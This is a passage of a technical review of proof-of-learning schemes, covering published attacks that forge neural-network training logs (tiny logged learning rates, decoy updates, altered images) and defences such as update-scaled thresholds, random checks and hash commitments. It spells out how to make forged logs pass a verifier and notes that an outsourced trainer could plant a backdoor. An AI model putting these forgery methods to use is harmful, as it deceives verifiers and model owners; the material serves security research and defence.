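Two further experiments made the forger's task harder. In the first, Zhang and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into two sets with no pictures in common, trained the honest model on one and forged the log with the other. If the owner and the thief both submit logs based on the same pictures, the verifier can compare the two sets for signs of tampering. Using separate sets prevents that comparison, and Attacks II and III still worked. Both sets came from the same collection, however, so the experiment shows only that a forger does not need the owner's exact pictures. A forger may still need similar ones.

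In the second experiment, the group trained the honest model on a Tesla V100, the fastest of four graphics processors, and made forgeries on all four. Even on the slowest, a Tesla T4, forging took less time than training had taken on the V100.

The forged logs were so short that a verifier might have noticed. A log of 1,000 steps covers less than three epochs of CIFAR-10, whereas the honest run took 200 epochs. Zhang and colleagues argue that a verifier could not catch the forger by requiring a minimum number of steps, because the forged log's number of steps, T', can be about as large as the honest number. Their results support this only for the ImageNet subset, where Attack III saved time with up to 18,000 steps, compared with 20,200 in the honest run. On CIFAR-10, forging saved time only up to 6,000 steps, or about 15 epochs. Requiring at least 30 epochs there would have made both attacks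 slower than training, but it might also have rejected an honest prover who had found an unusually fast way to train.

### The designers' objections

In a May 2022 reply, Fang and colleagues, several of whom had designed the original scheme, accepted that it had weaknesses but disputed the evidence for the attacks. In their later paper, they wrote that the existing forgeries were either impossible to reproduce or easy to prevent.

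Their main complaint was that Zhang and colleagues had let the attacker choose the checkpoint interval, k, when the verifier should set it. A larger k requires a larger δ, which makes forgery easier. They reported that the attack failed on CIFAR-100 with k = 10.

The 2021 paper does not clearly let the verifier choose k. Jia and colleagues list k among the inputs for creating a log and discuss it mostly as a way for the prover to limit storage. Their verification procedure takes Q and δ as settings, but not k. Zhang's choice was also not lenient by that paper's standards, since the baseline there was one checkpoint per epoch (k = 390) and the released code defaulted to k = 100. Still, the objection is sound as advice, because nothing prevents a verifier from demanding k = 10, which for ResNet-20 would mean 7,800 checkpoints and about 8 gigabytes of storage.

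The reason the attack failed at k = 10 is less clear. Fang and colleagues point out that software adds small constants to some calculations for numerical stability, so the gradient does not quite reach zero even when the network classifies a picture perfectly. A very small δ would then rule out Attack II. But their test reduced k and δ by about the same factor. A tenth of the tolerance requires ten times as many intervals, but each has a tenth of the steps, so T' stays the same. The weights also have only a tenth as many steps in which to drift, so the attack should be about as hard as before. Fang and colleagues report the failure without error figures. More generally, they found that the attack performed much worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, even after extensive tuning. The narrow range of 1,300 to 1,700 steps in Zhang's own results also suggests that Attack II had little margin on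 CIFAR-100.

The designers also suspected that the errors in Zhang's honest logs were ten times lower because Zhang and colleagues had created and checked the logs on one machine. They objected that an attacker would not normally have access to the verifier's hardware. This casts doubt on how closely Zhang and colleagues reproduced the scheme, but it does not weaken the attack, because the honest error was the standard that the forgeries had to meet. If honest logs have errors ten times as large, the verifier must set δ ten times higher, and the forger can space the checkpoints ten times farther apart. The error in a forged log comes mostly from that spacing, which is the same on any machine.

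When the reply appeared, Zhang and colleagues had not provided their code, so the designers could not check the results directly. For their later paper, Fang and colleagues wrote their own version of Attack II and also used code that Zhang's group had by then released. They tested their version against a verifier that re-ran every update, with a normalized threshold of 0.008, about a quarter of the honest error that Zhang had measured. The attack passed at every step on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The group with most reason to doubt the central finding thus confirmed it, and the charge of irreproducibility now applies only to Attack I and to settings such as k = 10.

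Fang and colleagues also objected that the attacker had to know δ, which they thought a verifier had no reason to reveal. But in their own threat model, the attacker knows both δ and Q. A forger could also succeed without knowing δ exactly by keeping the errors below those of an honest log, as Zhang and colleagues did.

Fang and colleagues' last objection was that the attacks would not converge if the owner kept the training pictures from the thief by publishing only their fingerprints. Zhang's experiment with separate halves of CIFAR-10 suggests that this would give limited protection, because a thief may have similar pictures from elsewhere.

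### Two counts of the cost

The two groups estimated the computation needed for forging differently. Zhang and colleagues counted gradient computations. Each forged step in Attack II needs one gradient for the ordinary update and three for each round of adjusting the pixels, or 31 with ten rounds. Honest training needs one gradient per step, or 78,000 in all, so forging saves work as long as T', the number of forged steps, is below 78,000/31, or about 2,516. The number of rounds is uncertain because the paper's text gives ten but the supporting table's caption gives twenty. Twenty rounds would mean 61 gradients per step and a limit of about 1,279.

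Fang and colleagues measured computation in forward passes, in which the network processes a batch once. Computing a gradient requires a forward pass and a backward pass, and a backward pass takes about as long as two forward ones, so an honest step takes the equivalent of three. When they timed Zhang's released code, differentiating the gradient with respect to the pixels took far longer than Zhang had counted, and they estimated it at 40 forward passes. One round of adjustment then takes 43, and a forged step with ten rounds takes 431, including one for working out the intermediate weights. Honest training takes 234,000 forward passes, so forging would save computation only if T', the number of forged steps, were below about 543. A log of 1,000 steps, the shortest that passed on CIFAR-10, would take 1.8 times as much computation as honest training.

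Zhang's run times provide a test of both counts. If forging took as long as training at T' = 4,000, then one forged step took as long as 78,000/4,000, or about 20, honest steps. The same calculation for the other datasets gives:

| Dataset | Limit on T' from 31 gradients per step | Limit on T' from 431 forward passes per step | Limit on T' from measured run times | Honest steps in the time of one forged step |
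|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2,516 | 543 | 4,000 | 20 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,516 | 543 | 1,700 | 46 |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 652 | 141 | 3,000 | 7 |

Zhang's count of 31 honest steps is too high for two of the datasets and too low for the third, but it is the right order of magnitude. Fang's count amounts to 144 honest steps and is at least three times too high for all three. Part of the gap may arise because honest training also spends time loading pictures and saving checkpoints, which neither count includes. The program also stops adjusting a batch once its gradient is small enough, which may often take fewer than ten rounds. Fang and colleagues timed one operation on their own hardware, while Zhang and colleagues timed whole forgeries against whole training runs. The second comparison is closer to the scheme's requirement on the effort of forging.

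For Attack III, Zhang's count greatly overstates how long the forged log can be. It includes 31 gradients for each interval of 100 steps instead of for each step, which would allow up to 251,600 steps. But each gradient covers 12,800 pictures rather than 128 and takes about a hundred times as much arithmetic. The attack would save that much time only if the hardware could process all the pictures at once. They did not fit into memory, so Zhang and colleagues had to load the batches separately. The measured limits on T' were 1.5 times those of Attack II on CIFAR-10, 2.4 times on CIFAR-100 and 6 times on the ImageNet subset.

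If the time needed grows in proportion to T', the shortest successful forgeries with Attack II took about 25 percent of the honest training time on CIFAR-10, 75 percent on CIFAR-100 and 17 percent on the ImageNet subset. With Attack III, they took about 17, 38 and 3 percent. These savings violate the requirement that forging take at least as much work as training, though a thief would have gained little on CIFAR-100. Nearly all of the remaining work went into altering images to keep the weights from changing, and Fang and colleagues soon found that a forger could get the same result by logging a tiny learning rate.

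## Forging without training: tiny learning rates and decoy updates

A training step moves the weights by the learning rate times the gradient. Zhang and colleagues kept the weights from moving much in their forged steps by shrinking the gradient, which meant altering thousands of pictures. In August 2022, Fang and colleagues posted a forgery called the infinitesimal update attack, which shrinks the learning rate instead. This takes no computation, because the learning rate is a number that the prover writes in the log. Their paper, revised in April 2023, also describes the blindfold top-Q attack, in which the forger does a little real training in each epoch for the verifier to check and makes up the rest.

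### A learning rate near zero

The forger draws random starting weights, which pass the initialization test because they are random, and spaces the checkpoints evenly along the straight line to the stolen weights, as in Attack II. The forger logs a learning rate close to zero for every step. The other entries, including the training data, can be arbitrary.

When the verifier loads one of these checkpoints and performs the k steps, the weights end up almost exactly where they began. Let ĝ be the update in the log and ĝ' the update that the verifier gets by re-running it. The reproduction error is the distance between the two, and the triangle inequality limits it:

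‖ĝ − ĝ'‖ ≤ ‖ĝ‖ + ‖ĝ'‖

In an honest log, both updates are much longer than δ, and the error is small because they nearly agree. In the forged log they do not agree. ĝ is a short step towards the stolen model and ĝ' barely changes the weights, but both are so short that the difference between them is also below δ. The verifier compares only this difference with δ, so it accepts both logs.

Suppose the starting point is 70 away from the stolen weights and the log has the full 78,000 steps, so k = 100 gives 780 checkpoints. Neighbouring checkpoints are then 70/780, or about 0.09, apart. Dividing by the reference distance of 71.5 gives a normalized error of 0.0013. The normalized threshold in the experiments was 0.008 (about 0.57 in absolute terms), more than six times this error.

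The re-run moves the weights very little. If the gradient has a length of about 8, as it did for the unaltered pictures in Zhang's experiments, a hundred steps at a learning rate of 10^-6 move the weights by at most about 0.0008. More unusual data might produce longer gradients, but the forger can compensate by lowering the rate further. At a low enough rate, each change is smaller than the last digit the computer stores, and the re-run returns the earlier checkpoint unchanged.

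The learning rate does not have to be that conspicuous. The logged update uses 0.09 of the 0.57 that the verifier tolerates, which leaves 0.48 for the re-run, or 0.0048 per step. With a gradient of length 8, any learning rate below about 0.0006 would pass. That is roughly a seventeenth of the default in the designers' code, although momentum could require a rate ten times lower. Honest trainers often lower the learning rate by factors like these towards the end of a run, so a verifier could not reject every log that contains a low rate. A low rate from the first step would look odd to a person reading the log, but the verification procedure does not check for this.

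Fang and colleagues tested the attack on the same two networks as Attack II and against the same verifier, which re-ran every update. The forged logs passed, with errors far below the threshold at every step. On CIFAR-100, the errors were less than a tenth of Attack II's.

A verifier could respond by lowering δ, but this would reject honest provers long before it caught the forger. Looking for checkpoints that lie on a straight line wouldn't help much either, because any path made of short enough updates will pass. In the example, 780 updates of up to 0.57 each could cover more than six times the straight-line distance, so the forger could easily take an indirect path. A threshold that scales with the length of the update stops this attack.

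### Saving checkpoints more often

A smaller k, which Fang and colleagues had recommended against Attack II, does nothing against the infinitesimal update attack. With more checkpoints on the same line, each one is closer to the next:

| Checkpoint interval k | Checkpoints in the log | Distance between neighbours | Normalized distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 390 | 200 | 0.35 | 0.0049 |
| 100 | 780 | 0.09 | 0.0013 |
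| 10 | 7,800 | 0.009 | 0.00013 |
| 1 | 78,000 | 0.0009 | 0.000013 |

The errors of honest logs also shrink, but they remain much larger than the forged errors. At an interval of k = 100, Zhang's honest error was about 25 times the forged one. At k = 1, the largest honest error that Jia and colleagues measured was about 0.001, roughly 80 times the forged one. At either interval, a fixed threshold that accepts the honest log also accepts the forgery.

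The forger must store as many checkpoints as an honest prover to submit a log of the same length, and the designers counted storage among the resources a forgery requires. But a threshold of 0.57 would let the forger cover the distance in about 125 intervals instead of 780.

### What the forger no longer needs

According to Fang and colleagues, the earlier attack required the forger to have the training data, to know and be able to choose k, and to know δ. They considered this combination unrealistic, and the infinitesimal update attack requires none of the three.

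The training data no longer matters because the verifier's steps barely move the weights, whatever pictures they use. The forger can list any public pictures and compute their fingerprints, so keeping the owner's data private, which the designers had suggested as a defence against Zhang's attacks, gives no protection. The forger can also accept any k the verifier sets, since a smaller k only brings the checkpoints closer together. A forger who submits a full-length log does not need to know δ, because the log's errors are well below those of honest training.

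The attack also needs no search for suitable images, the step that had kept Zhang's forged logs short. Requiring a minimum number of epochs would therefore not stop it, because forging even a 200-epoch log takes very little work.

Fang and colleagues write that their forgers need to know only the weights of the stolen model. That is true of the infinitesimal update attack if the forger makes the log long enough. In the blindfold top-Q attack, the forger also needs to know how many updates the verifier will check.

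### Decoys for the verifier

The blindfold top-Q attack carries out the plan that Jia and colleagues had described in 2021 but not tried. A forger who knows Q proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the straight line from random weights to the stolen ones into equal parts, one per epoch, and use the division points as the checkpoints at which the epochs begin.
2. From the first checkpoint of each epoch, train for Q × k real steps with a large learning rate. Save a checkpoint every k steps and note the length of each update. These Q updates are the decoys.
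3. Fill the rest of the epoch with evenly spaced checkpoints on a straight line from the last decoy to the start of the next epoch. Each of these filler updates must be shorter than the shortest decoy.

The verifier ranks the updates by length, selects the decoys, re-runs them and finds them correct. It never checks the fillers, which no training step could have produced.

The third step limits when the attack can work, because the decoys usually lead away from the line and the fillers have to lead back. Suppose that an epoch has m updates and that every decoy has length L. In the worst case, the fillers must cover the full length of the decoys, QL, plus the epoch's own share of the line, which is 70/200 = 0.35 in the example above. Each of the m − Q fillers then has length (QL + 0.35)/(m − Q). This is less than L only if

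(m − 2Q)L > 0.35

To be sure of success, the forger therefore needs more than twice as many updates in each epoch as the verifier checks. With k = 100, an epoch of 390 steps has only three complete intervals. That is enough against Q = 1 but not against Q = 2, the default in the designers' code, unless the second decoy happens to lead most of the way back. At Q = 3 the verifier checks all three intervals, so the forger has none left to fake. But the verifier then re-runs 77 percent of the training, compared with 51 percent at Q = 2.

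Shorter intervals leave the forger a wide margin. With k = 10, an epoch has 39 updates, and with Q = 5 the decoys only have to be longer than 0.35/29, or about 0.012. A single step with a gradient of length 8 and a learning rate of 0.01 covers 0.08, so the forger might not need an unusually large learning rate. This weakens two of the difficulties that Jia and colleagues foresaw for such a forger: very large steps are hard to reproduce, and they ruin the model's accuracy.

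Fang and colleagues tested the attack with five decoys per epoch against a verifier with Q = 5. Five separate updates fit into an epoch of 390 steps only if k is 78 or less. The verifier selected the decoys every time and found no invalid updates. It found invalid updates only when it checked more than five updates per epoch. The attack therefore depends on the forger not underestimating Q. A forger who is unsure of Q can add more decoys, each of which takes k training steps.

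### Counting the computation

Fang and colleagues compared the attacks by the computation needed for each checkpoint interval, measured in forward passes. Honest training takes three per step, or 3k for an interval of k steps.

The infinitesimal update attack only has to calculate the next point on the line, which takes about one operation per weight. The paper counts this as one forward pass, which is a generous upper limit. A forward pass uses each weight at least once for every picture in the batch, so a batch of 128 pictures takes at least 128 times as many operations. For ResNet-20, all 780 checkpoints together take about 210 million operations, or about a second on an ordinary laptop.

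In the blindfold top-Q attack, an interval with a decoy takes 3k forward passes for the training and one for the interpolation. An interval without a decoy takes just one. If an epoch has s updates, Q of them decoys, the average is

[Q(3k + 1) + (s − Q)]/s = 3kQ/s + 1

The paper defines s as the number of training steps in an epoch, but the derivation works only if s is the number of logged updates, which is smaller by a factor of k. With k = 100 and Q = 1, s is 3.9 and the average is about 78 forward passes per interval. Using 390 for s would give an average of fewer than two forward passes, even though the forger performs a hundred real training steps in every epoch.

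The table compares the methods for k = 100 and Q = 1. In the formula for Attack II, n is the number of rounds of adjusting the pictures, which is ten here.

| Method | Forward passes per interval | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Honest training | 3k | 300 |
| Attack II | (43n + 1)k | 43,100 |
| Blindfold top-Q attack | 3kQ/s + 1 | 78 |
| Infinitesimal update attack | at most 1 | at most 1 |

Attack II saved work by using far fewer intervals than an honest log, so comparing the attacks by single intervals is unfair to it. By Zhang's measured run times, the shortest successful Attack II forgery on CIFAR-10 took about a quarter as long as honest training, or the equivalent of roughly 58,500 forward passes. A full-length log made with the infinitesimal update attack takes at most 780 forward passes. The infinitesimal update attack therefore reduces the work at least 75-fold even by the measure most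 favourable to Attack II, and at least 300-fold compared with honest training.

The blindfold attack saves less computation. In each epoch, the forger trains for Q × k steps, the same number that the verifier re-runs. With Q = 1, both perform about 26 percent of the original training when k = 100, and about 0.3 percent when k = 1. As long as Q is less than half the number of updates in an epoch, any top-Q check with a known Q that takes less computation than training can also be forged with less computation than training.

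### Reproducibility and representativeness

Fang and colleagues traced the two attacks to two assumptions in the original scheme, which they named reproducibility and representativeness.

Reproducibility means that anyone with the logged data and settings can repeat each honest training step to within a small error. Formally, there is a bound δ such that

‖W_{t+1} − U(W_t, D_t, M_t)‖ ≤ δ

for every step t, where U(W_t, D_t, M_t) stands for the weights that the verifier gets by starting from W_t and training on the logged batch D_t with the logged settings M_t.

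The assumption that an honest training step lands within δ of its re-run may well be true, and it ensures that honest logs pass if the verifier uses δ as the threshold. But the verifier also needs the converse, that any step within δ of its re-run is honest, and the assumption doesn't imply this. In the infinitesimal update attack, every step is within δ of its re-run although none of them came from training.

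Using one δ for the whole run makes the gap larger. If the noise varies from step to step, δ has to be high enough for the noisiest honest step, which makes it looser than necessary at every quieter step, and a forger can exploit this. Fang and colleagues describe choosing δ as a detection problem, in which a lower threshold rejects more forged steps but also more honest ones. No fixed value is a good compromise against the infinitesimal update attack, because the forged errors are smaller than the honest ones.

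Representativeness concerns which updates to re-run. Fang and colleagues call a subset of the updates representative if it contains at least one invalid update whenever the whole log does, so checking it is as good as checking everything. They assume that a representative subset smaller than the full log exists. Taken literally, that is almost always true. If a log contains an invalid update, that update alone is a representative subset, and if it contains none, any subset is representative. But the verifier needs a way to find a representative subset without already knowing which updates are invalid, and with less computation than checking them all.

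Top-Q selection is not enough because it considers the length of each update in isolation. Fang and colleagues argue that a sound rule would have to account for how updates depend on one another, for example by finding updates that could not exist if earlier ones were wrong. They regard finding such a rule as an open problem. Part of the difficulty is that the result of a training step depends on the current weights, the batch and the settings, not on how those weights were produced. Jia and colleagues used this property to justify checking a run in pieces, but it also lets a forger begin a valid step from an invented checkpoint. Re-running that step does not show where the checkpoint came from.

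Different changes to verification would stop the two attacks. If a verifier could repeat training exactly, it could set δ to zero and reject the infinitesimal update attack at the first interval it checked, but it would still accept the blindfold attack because the decoys are real updates. Re-running every update would catch the blindfold attack as long as the fillers exceeded δ, but tiny learning rates would still pass.

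### Attempts with real training steps

Doing both would defeat any structurally correct spoof, but not a stochastic spoof, in which every step is real. Fang and colleagues looked for a stochastic spoof but did not find one. They tested whether a forger could reorder the training data, and also tried to create new data that would lead to the stolen weights. To create this data, they alternated between adjusting it to bring the model closer to the stolen one and training the model on it in the usual way. The two goals often conflicted, so the distance to the stolen weights rose while the training loss fell, or the reverse.

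Fang and colleagues also gave the forger control over the training rule itself, which the scheme does not allow. They adapted regularized nonlinear acceleration, a technique that speeds up training by combining the results of several earlier steps. The forger trains normally for a few steps, records the updates, then combines them in whatever proportions bring the weights closest to the stolen model, while claiming that the proportions come from a custom training method. With ten such combinations per epoch on CIFAR-10, the distance to the stolen weights fell steadily but was still far from zero after 200 epochs, when the forger had done as much training as the honest prover. Fang and colleagues concluded that a method of this kind probably does not exist yet, but acknowledged that their trials could not cover every possible attack.

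## Stricter thresholds and less predictable checks

A forger can pass verification with tiny learning rates because the verifier applies the same tolerance to every update. Decoys also work because the forger knows which updates the verifier will re-run. The verifier can change both its tolerance and how it selects updates without asking an honest prover for anything new.

Shortening the checkpoint interval k does not help against attacks that use tiny learning rates. The other proposals change the threshold, which updates the verifier checks, or what it measures.

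### Thresholds that change during training

Zhang and colleagues suggested a high threshold early in training and a lower one later, because honest errors usually shrink as training goes on, while the errors in their forgeries stayed level. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) saw the same decline in the gradients of newer models, including a language model with four billion parameters.

Zhang and colleagues also pointed out that a forger could get round their proposal by putting the checkpoints closer together towards the end. Suppose a forger using tiny learning rates has to cover a distance of 70 in 780 intervals, and the threshold drops from 0.57 to 0.057 halfway through. Updates of 0.17 in the first half and 0.01 in the second cover 390 × 0.17 + 390 × 0.01 = 70.2, and each update is less than a third of its threshold.

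More generally, this forger succeeds whenever the thresholds for all the intervals add up to well over the distance to the stolen weights. To stop it, the verifier would need an average threshold below 70/780, or about 0.09. If the forger starts from rank-matched weights, which can be as close as a distance of 24, the average has to be below about 0.03. Zhang and colleagues measured an honest error of about 2.4 at this interval, so honest logs would pass only if their errors were far smaller for most of the run.

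### A threshold that scales with the update

Fang and colleagues proposed comparing the error with the length of the update itself. If g is the logged update and g′ is the one the verifier gets by re-running it, the verifier accepts only if

‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

where α is a constant. They reasoned that noise does the most damage to training when it changes the direction of an update. Since training works despite the noise, an honest update and its re-run should point in roughly the same direction. A fixed threshold does not check this when both updates are short.

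In the earlier example of the infinitesimal update attack, g had a length of 0.09 and g′ at most 0.0008. The difference between them is at least 0.089, while the limit with α = 1 is at most 0.0008, so the update fails by a factor of more than a hundred. Lowering the learning rate further also lowers the limit, which is zero if the re-run leaves the weights unchanged. Adding checkpoints shortens g but does not make it agree with g′.

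If the forger instead raised the learning rate until g′ was as long as g, the difference would still exceed the limit of 0.09. Two unrelated directions in a space of 270,000 weights are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the difference would be about √2 × 0.09, or 0.13.

With α = 1, the rule limits the angle between the two updates to 60 degrees. Let a be the length of the shorter update, b the length of the longer one and θ the angle between them. By the law of cosines,

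‖g − g′‖² = a² + b² − 2ab cos θ

The rule requires this to be less than a², which gives b² < 2ab cos θ, or cos θ > b/(2a). Since b is at least a, cos θ must be greater than 1/2, so θ is less than 60 degrees. Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, the longer update must also be less than twice as long as the shorter one (b < 2a).

For other values of α up to 2, the same calculation gives a maximum angle of 2 arcsin(α/2), which is 29 degrees for α = 0.5 and just under 6 degrees for α = 0.1. Using the shorter of the two lengths makes the rule stricter. If the verifier compared the error only with the length of g, a re-run at almost 90 degrees could pass at α = 1, provided it was short enough.

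Fang and colleagues tested the rule with α = 1 on Attack II and the infinitesimal update attack, using a verifier that re-ran every update. Both forgeries consistently exceeded the new threshold. The researchers write that the rule defeats all attacks known at the time, but whether it defeats the blindfold top-Q attack depends on which updates the verifier re-runs. That attack's made-up fillers should fail the new rule however short they are, but a verifier using top-Q selection would still re-run only the decoys.

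Honest training with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual passed in all five runs, so the rule does not simply reject short updates. This result is expected if most of the noise comes from computing the gradient, because lowering the learning rate then shrinks the noise and the update by the same factor.

### When honest updates disappear in the noise

Some errors do not shrink with the learning rate. The designers suggested saving checkpoints at half precision to reduce storage, which rounds each weight by up to about one part in 2,000. For ResNet-20, whose trained weights have a length of 55.5, this rounding can move a checkpoint by up to 0.027. Late in training, a single honest step with a learning rate of 0.001 and a gradient of length 8 moves the weights by only 0.008. A verifier checking single steps could therefore reject an honest step with α = 1. At ordinary precision, the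 rounding error is about 8,000 times smaller and hardly matters.

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much honest relative errors vary. It divides the error by the length of the verifier's own update, over segments of 50 training steps. The verifier trains its own model, re-runs segments of that training, and sets the tolerance at ten times the largest relative error it finds. For a small network that distinguishes cats from dogs, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 depending on the verifier's run, so the largest relative errors in the verifiers' own segments ranged from 0.005 to 0.084.

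Even with this tenfold margin, the check rejected about 3 percent of honest runs of that network. In each of these runs, at least one segment had an error at least ten times as large as any the verifier had seen in its own segments. The tolerance was also loose enough to let a forged segment pass. In one forged run, the prover had computed only the first 35 of the 50 steps in a segment that the verifier checked, but the segment passed because its error was 0.58 and the tolerance was 0.65.

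### What a forger would need to do now

Fang and colleagues tested the relative threshold on forgeries built to beat a fixed one. A forger who knows the new rule has to log updates that roughly agree with real ones, which requires computing real gradients, whereas the infinitesimal update attack needed almost no computation. But with α = 1, the forger can still steer the logged weights.

Suppose the forger trains for k real steps from the current checkpoint, which moves the weights a distance L at right angles to the direction of the stolen weights. The forger logs an update of the same length, turned just under 60 degrees towards the stolen weights. The verifier re-runs the k steps, gets the real update, and accepts the logged one. The logged update points about 30 degrees away from the target, so it brings the weights closer by L cos 30°, or about 0.87L.

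With L = 1, the forger takes about 80 intervals to reduce the distance to the stolen weights from 70 to about 1. After that, the forger can halve the remaining distance in each interval, lowering the learning rate to match. Seven more intervals bring the weights within 0.01 of the stolen ones, which is less than the largest error in re-running a single honest step (0.07). With k = 100, the whole log takes about 8,700 training steps, or 11 percent of an honest run.

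This attack has been calculated but not tested. An update of length 1 is plausible, because 100 steps with a gradient of length 8 and a learning rate of 0.01 move the weights by 0.8 if the steps' directions are unrelated and by 8 if they all point the same way. But real updates might point more than 90 degrees away from the stolen weights, as all the single-picture steps in the earlier trials did, which would slow the forger's progress.

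A smaller α limits how much a forger can steer each update. With α = 0.1, an interval with L = 1 brings the forger closer by at most about 0.1, so the forger would need at least 700 intervals, compared with 780 in an honest run. Longer updates would reduce that number until they became too long to reproduce reliably. The protection from the relative threshold therefore depends on how far the verifier can lower α before honest updates start to fail.

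### The best threshold exists, but nobody can calculate it

Fang and colleagues proved that each update has a smallest threshold that accepts honest work at a chosen rate. If many people repeated the same training steps from the same checkpoint, hardware noise would make their updates differ slightly. As a ball centred on the average of these updates grows, the share of honest updates inside it rises from zero to one, without sudden jumps if the noise varies smoothly. At some smallest radius, the ball contains the share the verifier wants to accept, such as 99 percent.

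A companion lemma shows that if forged updates also follow a smooth distribution, there is a largest threshold that keeps the share of accepted forgeries below a chosen limit. If this threshold is lower than the smallest one that accepts enough honest updates, no threshold meets both requirements.

The lemmas give no method for finding either number. The smallest threshold that still accepts honest training depends on the distribution of the noise, which varies with the hardware, the software and the checkpoint. Fang and colleagues describe constructing an optimal test as an open problem. A verifier could estimate the distribution by re-running each update many times on different machines, but this could easily take more computation than the original training.

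Even the best threshold would not necessarily exclude forgeries. The companion lemma treats forged updates as random draws, but a real forger can choose every update so that it falls inside the ball.

Even a strict distance threshold leaves a forger a lot of room. Suppose the threshold is r, the length of honest noise, and that this noise spreads evenly over the 270,000 weights of ResNet-20. In any one direction, the noise typically amounts to r/√270,000, or about r/520. A forger can move the full distance r toward the stolen weights, about 520 times as far as noise typically would, and a test that measures only distance treats the two alike.

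### Choosing updates at random

A better threshold protects only the updates that the verifier re-runs, and a forger can counter a larger Q by adding more decoys. If the verifier instead selects updates at random after the prover has submitted the log, the forger cannot know where to put the real updates.

If j of the N updates in a log would fail a re-run, and the verifier checks m of them at random, the chance of missing all the bad ones is about

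(1 − j/N)^m

The standard ResNet-20 run has N = 780 updates with k = 100. If ten updates are bad and the verifier checks 50, it re-runs 5,000 training steps and still misses all ten with probability (770/780)^50, or about 52 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, it would have to check about 200 different updates, which takes 20,000 steps, the same as top-Q selection with Q = 1.

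Random and top-Q selection are good at finding different forgeries:

| Forgery | False updates among 780 | Chance that 50 random checks select none of them | What top-Q selects with Q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two real logs joined by one jump | 1 | 94% | The jump |
| Ten false updates hidden behind decoys | 10 | 52% | Only real updates |
| One decoy per epoch, everything else false | 580 | Practically 0% | Only real updates |
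| Tiny learning rates throughout | 780 | 0% | Only false updates |

If a verifier uses both rules together, the forgeries that can still pass are mainly those with a few false updates alongside larger real ones. Such a forgery saves little work if the log has to be full length. A forger who fakes ten of 780 updates must still do almost 99 percent of the training. A forger who fakes a tenth of the updates escapes 50 random checks only about once in 200 attempts.

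In outsourced training, however, one false update can matter a great deal, because a worker might alter a single segment to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. In the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, the verifier's ten random checks would have had a 1.5 to 12 percent chance of selecting any given segment.

The measured results roughly match the formula. When a forger had made up 10 percent of the run, the formula predicted that 35 percent of forgeries would escape ten checks, and between 31 and 49 percent did, depending on the network. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which describes a system for auditing the fine-tuning of private models, gives the same odds. If 100 of 1,000 blocks have been altered, checking 1 percent of the blocks detects the tampering about 65 percent of the time.

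Nguyen and colleagues suggest choosing the segments to check with random numbers from a source that does not exist until the prover has submitted the checkpoints, such as the next block of a public ledger. But if the verifier announces the selected segments epoch by epoch and the prover knows how many there will be, the prover can safely fake every segment after the last selected one. Selecting each segment independently with a fixed probability would avoid this.

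A modest chance of detection may be enough to deter forgery if cheating carries a penalty. With a 48 percent chance of being caught, a forger loses on average once the penalty exceeds about 1.1 times the gain from succeeding. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) applies this principle in a scheme for provers who want to maximize their income. The number of stages the verifier must check grows only with the logarithm of the number of stages in the run. However, the proof assumes that a false stage has a fixed minimum chance of failing when the verifier re-runs it.

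If δ is too loose, that assumption fails, and no way of selecting updates can make up for it. In the example with ten bad updates, 50 random checks have a 48 percent chance of producing a subset that gives the same verdict as the whole log, which Fang and colleagues call a representative subset.

But the formal definition counts update i as invalid only if ‖g_i − g_i′‖ > δ_i, where δ_i is the threshold for that update. In a log made with tiny learning rates, no update exceeds a loose fixed threshold, so every subset is representative and passes. A forger who uses decoys can also log tiny learning rates for the fillers, which then pass even if the verifier selects them.

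### Measuring accuracy along the way

The verifier can also test the model's performance at each checkpoint, as the designers suggested. For CIFAR-10, running the 10,000 test images through all 780 checkpoints takes about 61,600 forward passes, or 26 percent of the computation in honest training. Testing once per epoch reduces this to about 7 percent.

Zhang and colleagues used Attack III to forge checkpoints that would pass this test, and the forged checkpoints followed a similar accuracy curve to the honest ones on all three datasets. But Zhang and colleagues compared the logs at equal fractions of their length, so a verifier that counted steps would have seen accuracy improve much too quickly in the short forged log. The infinitesimal update attack allows a full-length log, which removes that clue. Its checkpoints also do not have to lie on a straight line, so the forger can look for a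 path with a believable accuracy curve.

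## Committing to data, seeds and dates in advance

The thresholds and selection rules described so far apply to a finished log, and the prover can choose everything in it. A commitment removes some of that freedom because the prover publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the data, the random seed or the whole log, and can't change the original later without the verifier noticing.

### Fingerprints and dates

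A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single bit of the file gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string, so a prover who publishes the hash of a picture today can show the picture next year and convince a verifier that it has not changed. Until then the hash hides the picture, unless the picture comes from a public collection such as CIFAR-10, in which case anyone could hash the whole collection and look for a match. The prover can prevent this by mixing a secret random number into each file before hashing it.

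A hash alone doesn't show when it was made, so the prover has a trusted service sign it with the current time, or posts it on a public ledger. The hashed file must then have existed by the recorded time, though it may be much older.

Fang and colleagues point out that hashing the data forces a forger to create the data for every update before submitting the log, not just for the updates the verifier selects. This matters only if the forger cannot predict which updates will be selected. Under top-Q selection, the verifier checks the largest updates, so a forger can commit to carefully altered pictures for those and arbitrary ones for the rest.

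In their May 2022 reply to Zhang's attacks, Fang and colleagues wrote that publishing hashes instead of the training data would easily address the scheme's weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues' forgeries using separate halves of CIFAR-10 are evidence against this. Fang's group later reported, from unpublished experiments, that training data was essential for Zhang's attacks. Both findings can be true if a forger needs images similar to the training data but not the same ones.

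Hashes give no protection against the infinitesimal update attack, which works with any data. They show that the prover fixed the data before verification, but not that anyone trained a model on it.

### What a date settles

If the owner publishes a timestamped commitment before the theft, the thief's log must have a later date. A court can then decide for the owner without re-running any training, however good the forgery is. A timestamped hash of the final weights would be enough for this, without a training log.

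The training log matters when publication dates do not settle the dispute. A thief who copies the weights before the owner publishes can publish first, and an owner who never published has no date to show. In outsourced training there is usually no rival claim, so a worker who forges a log is its first and only publisher, but the early date does not show that the worker trained anything.

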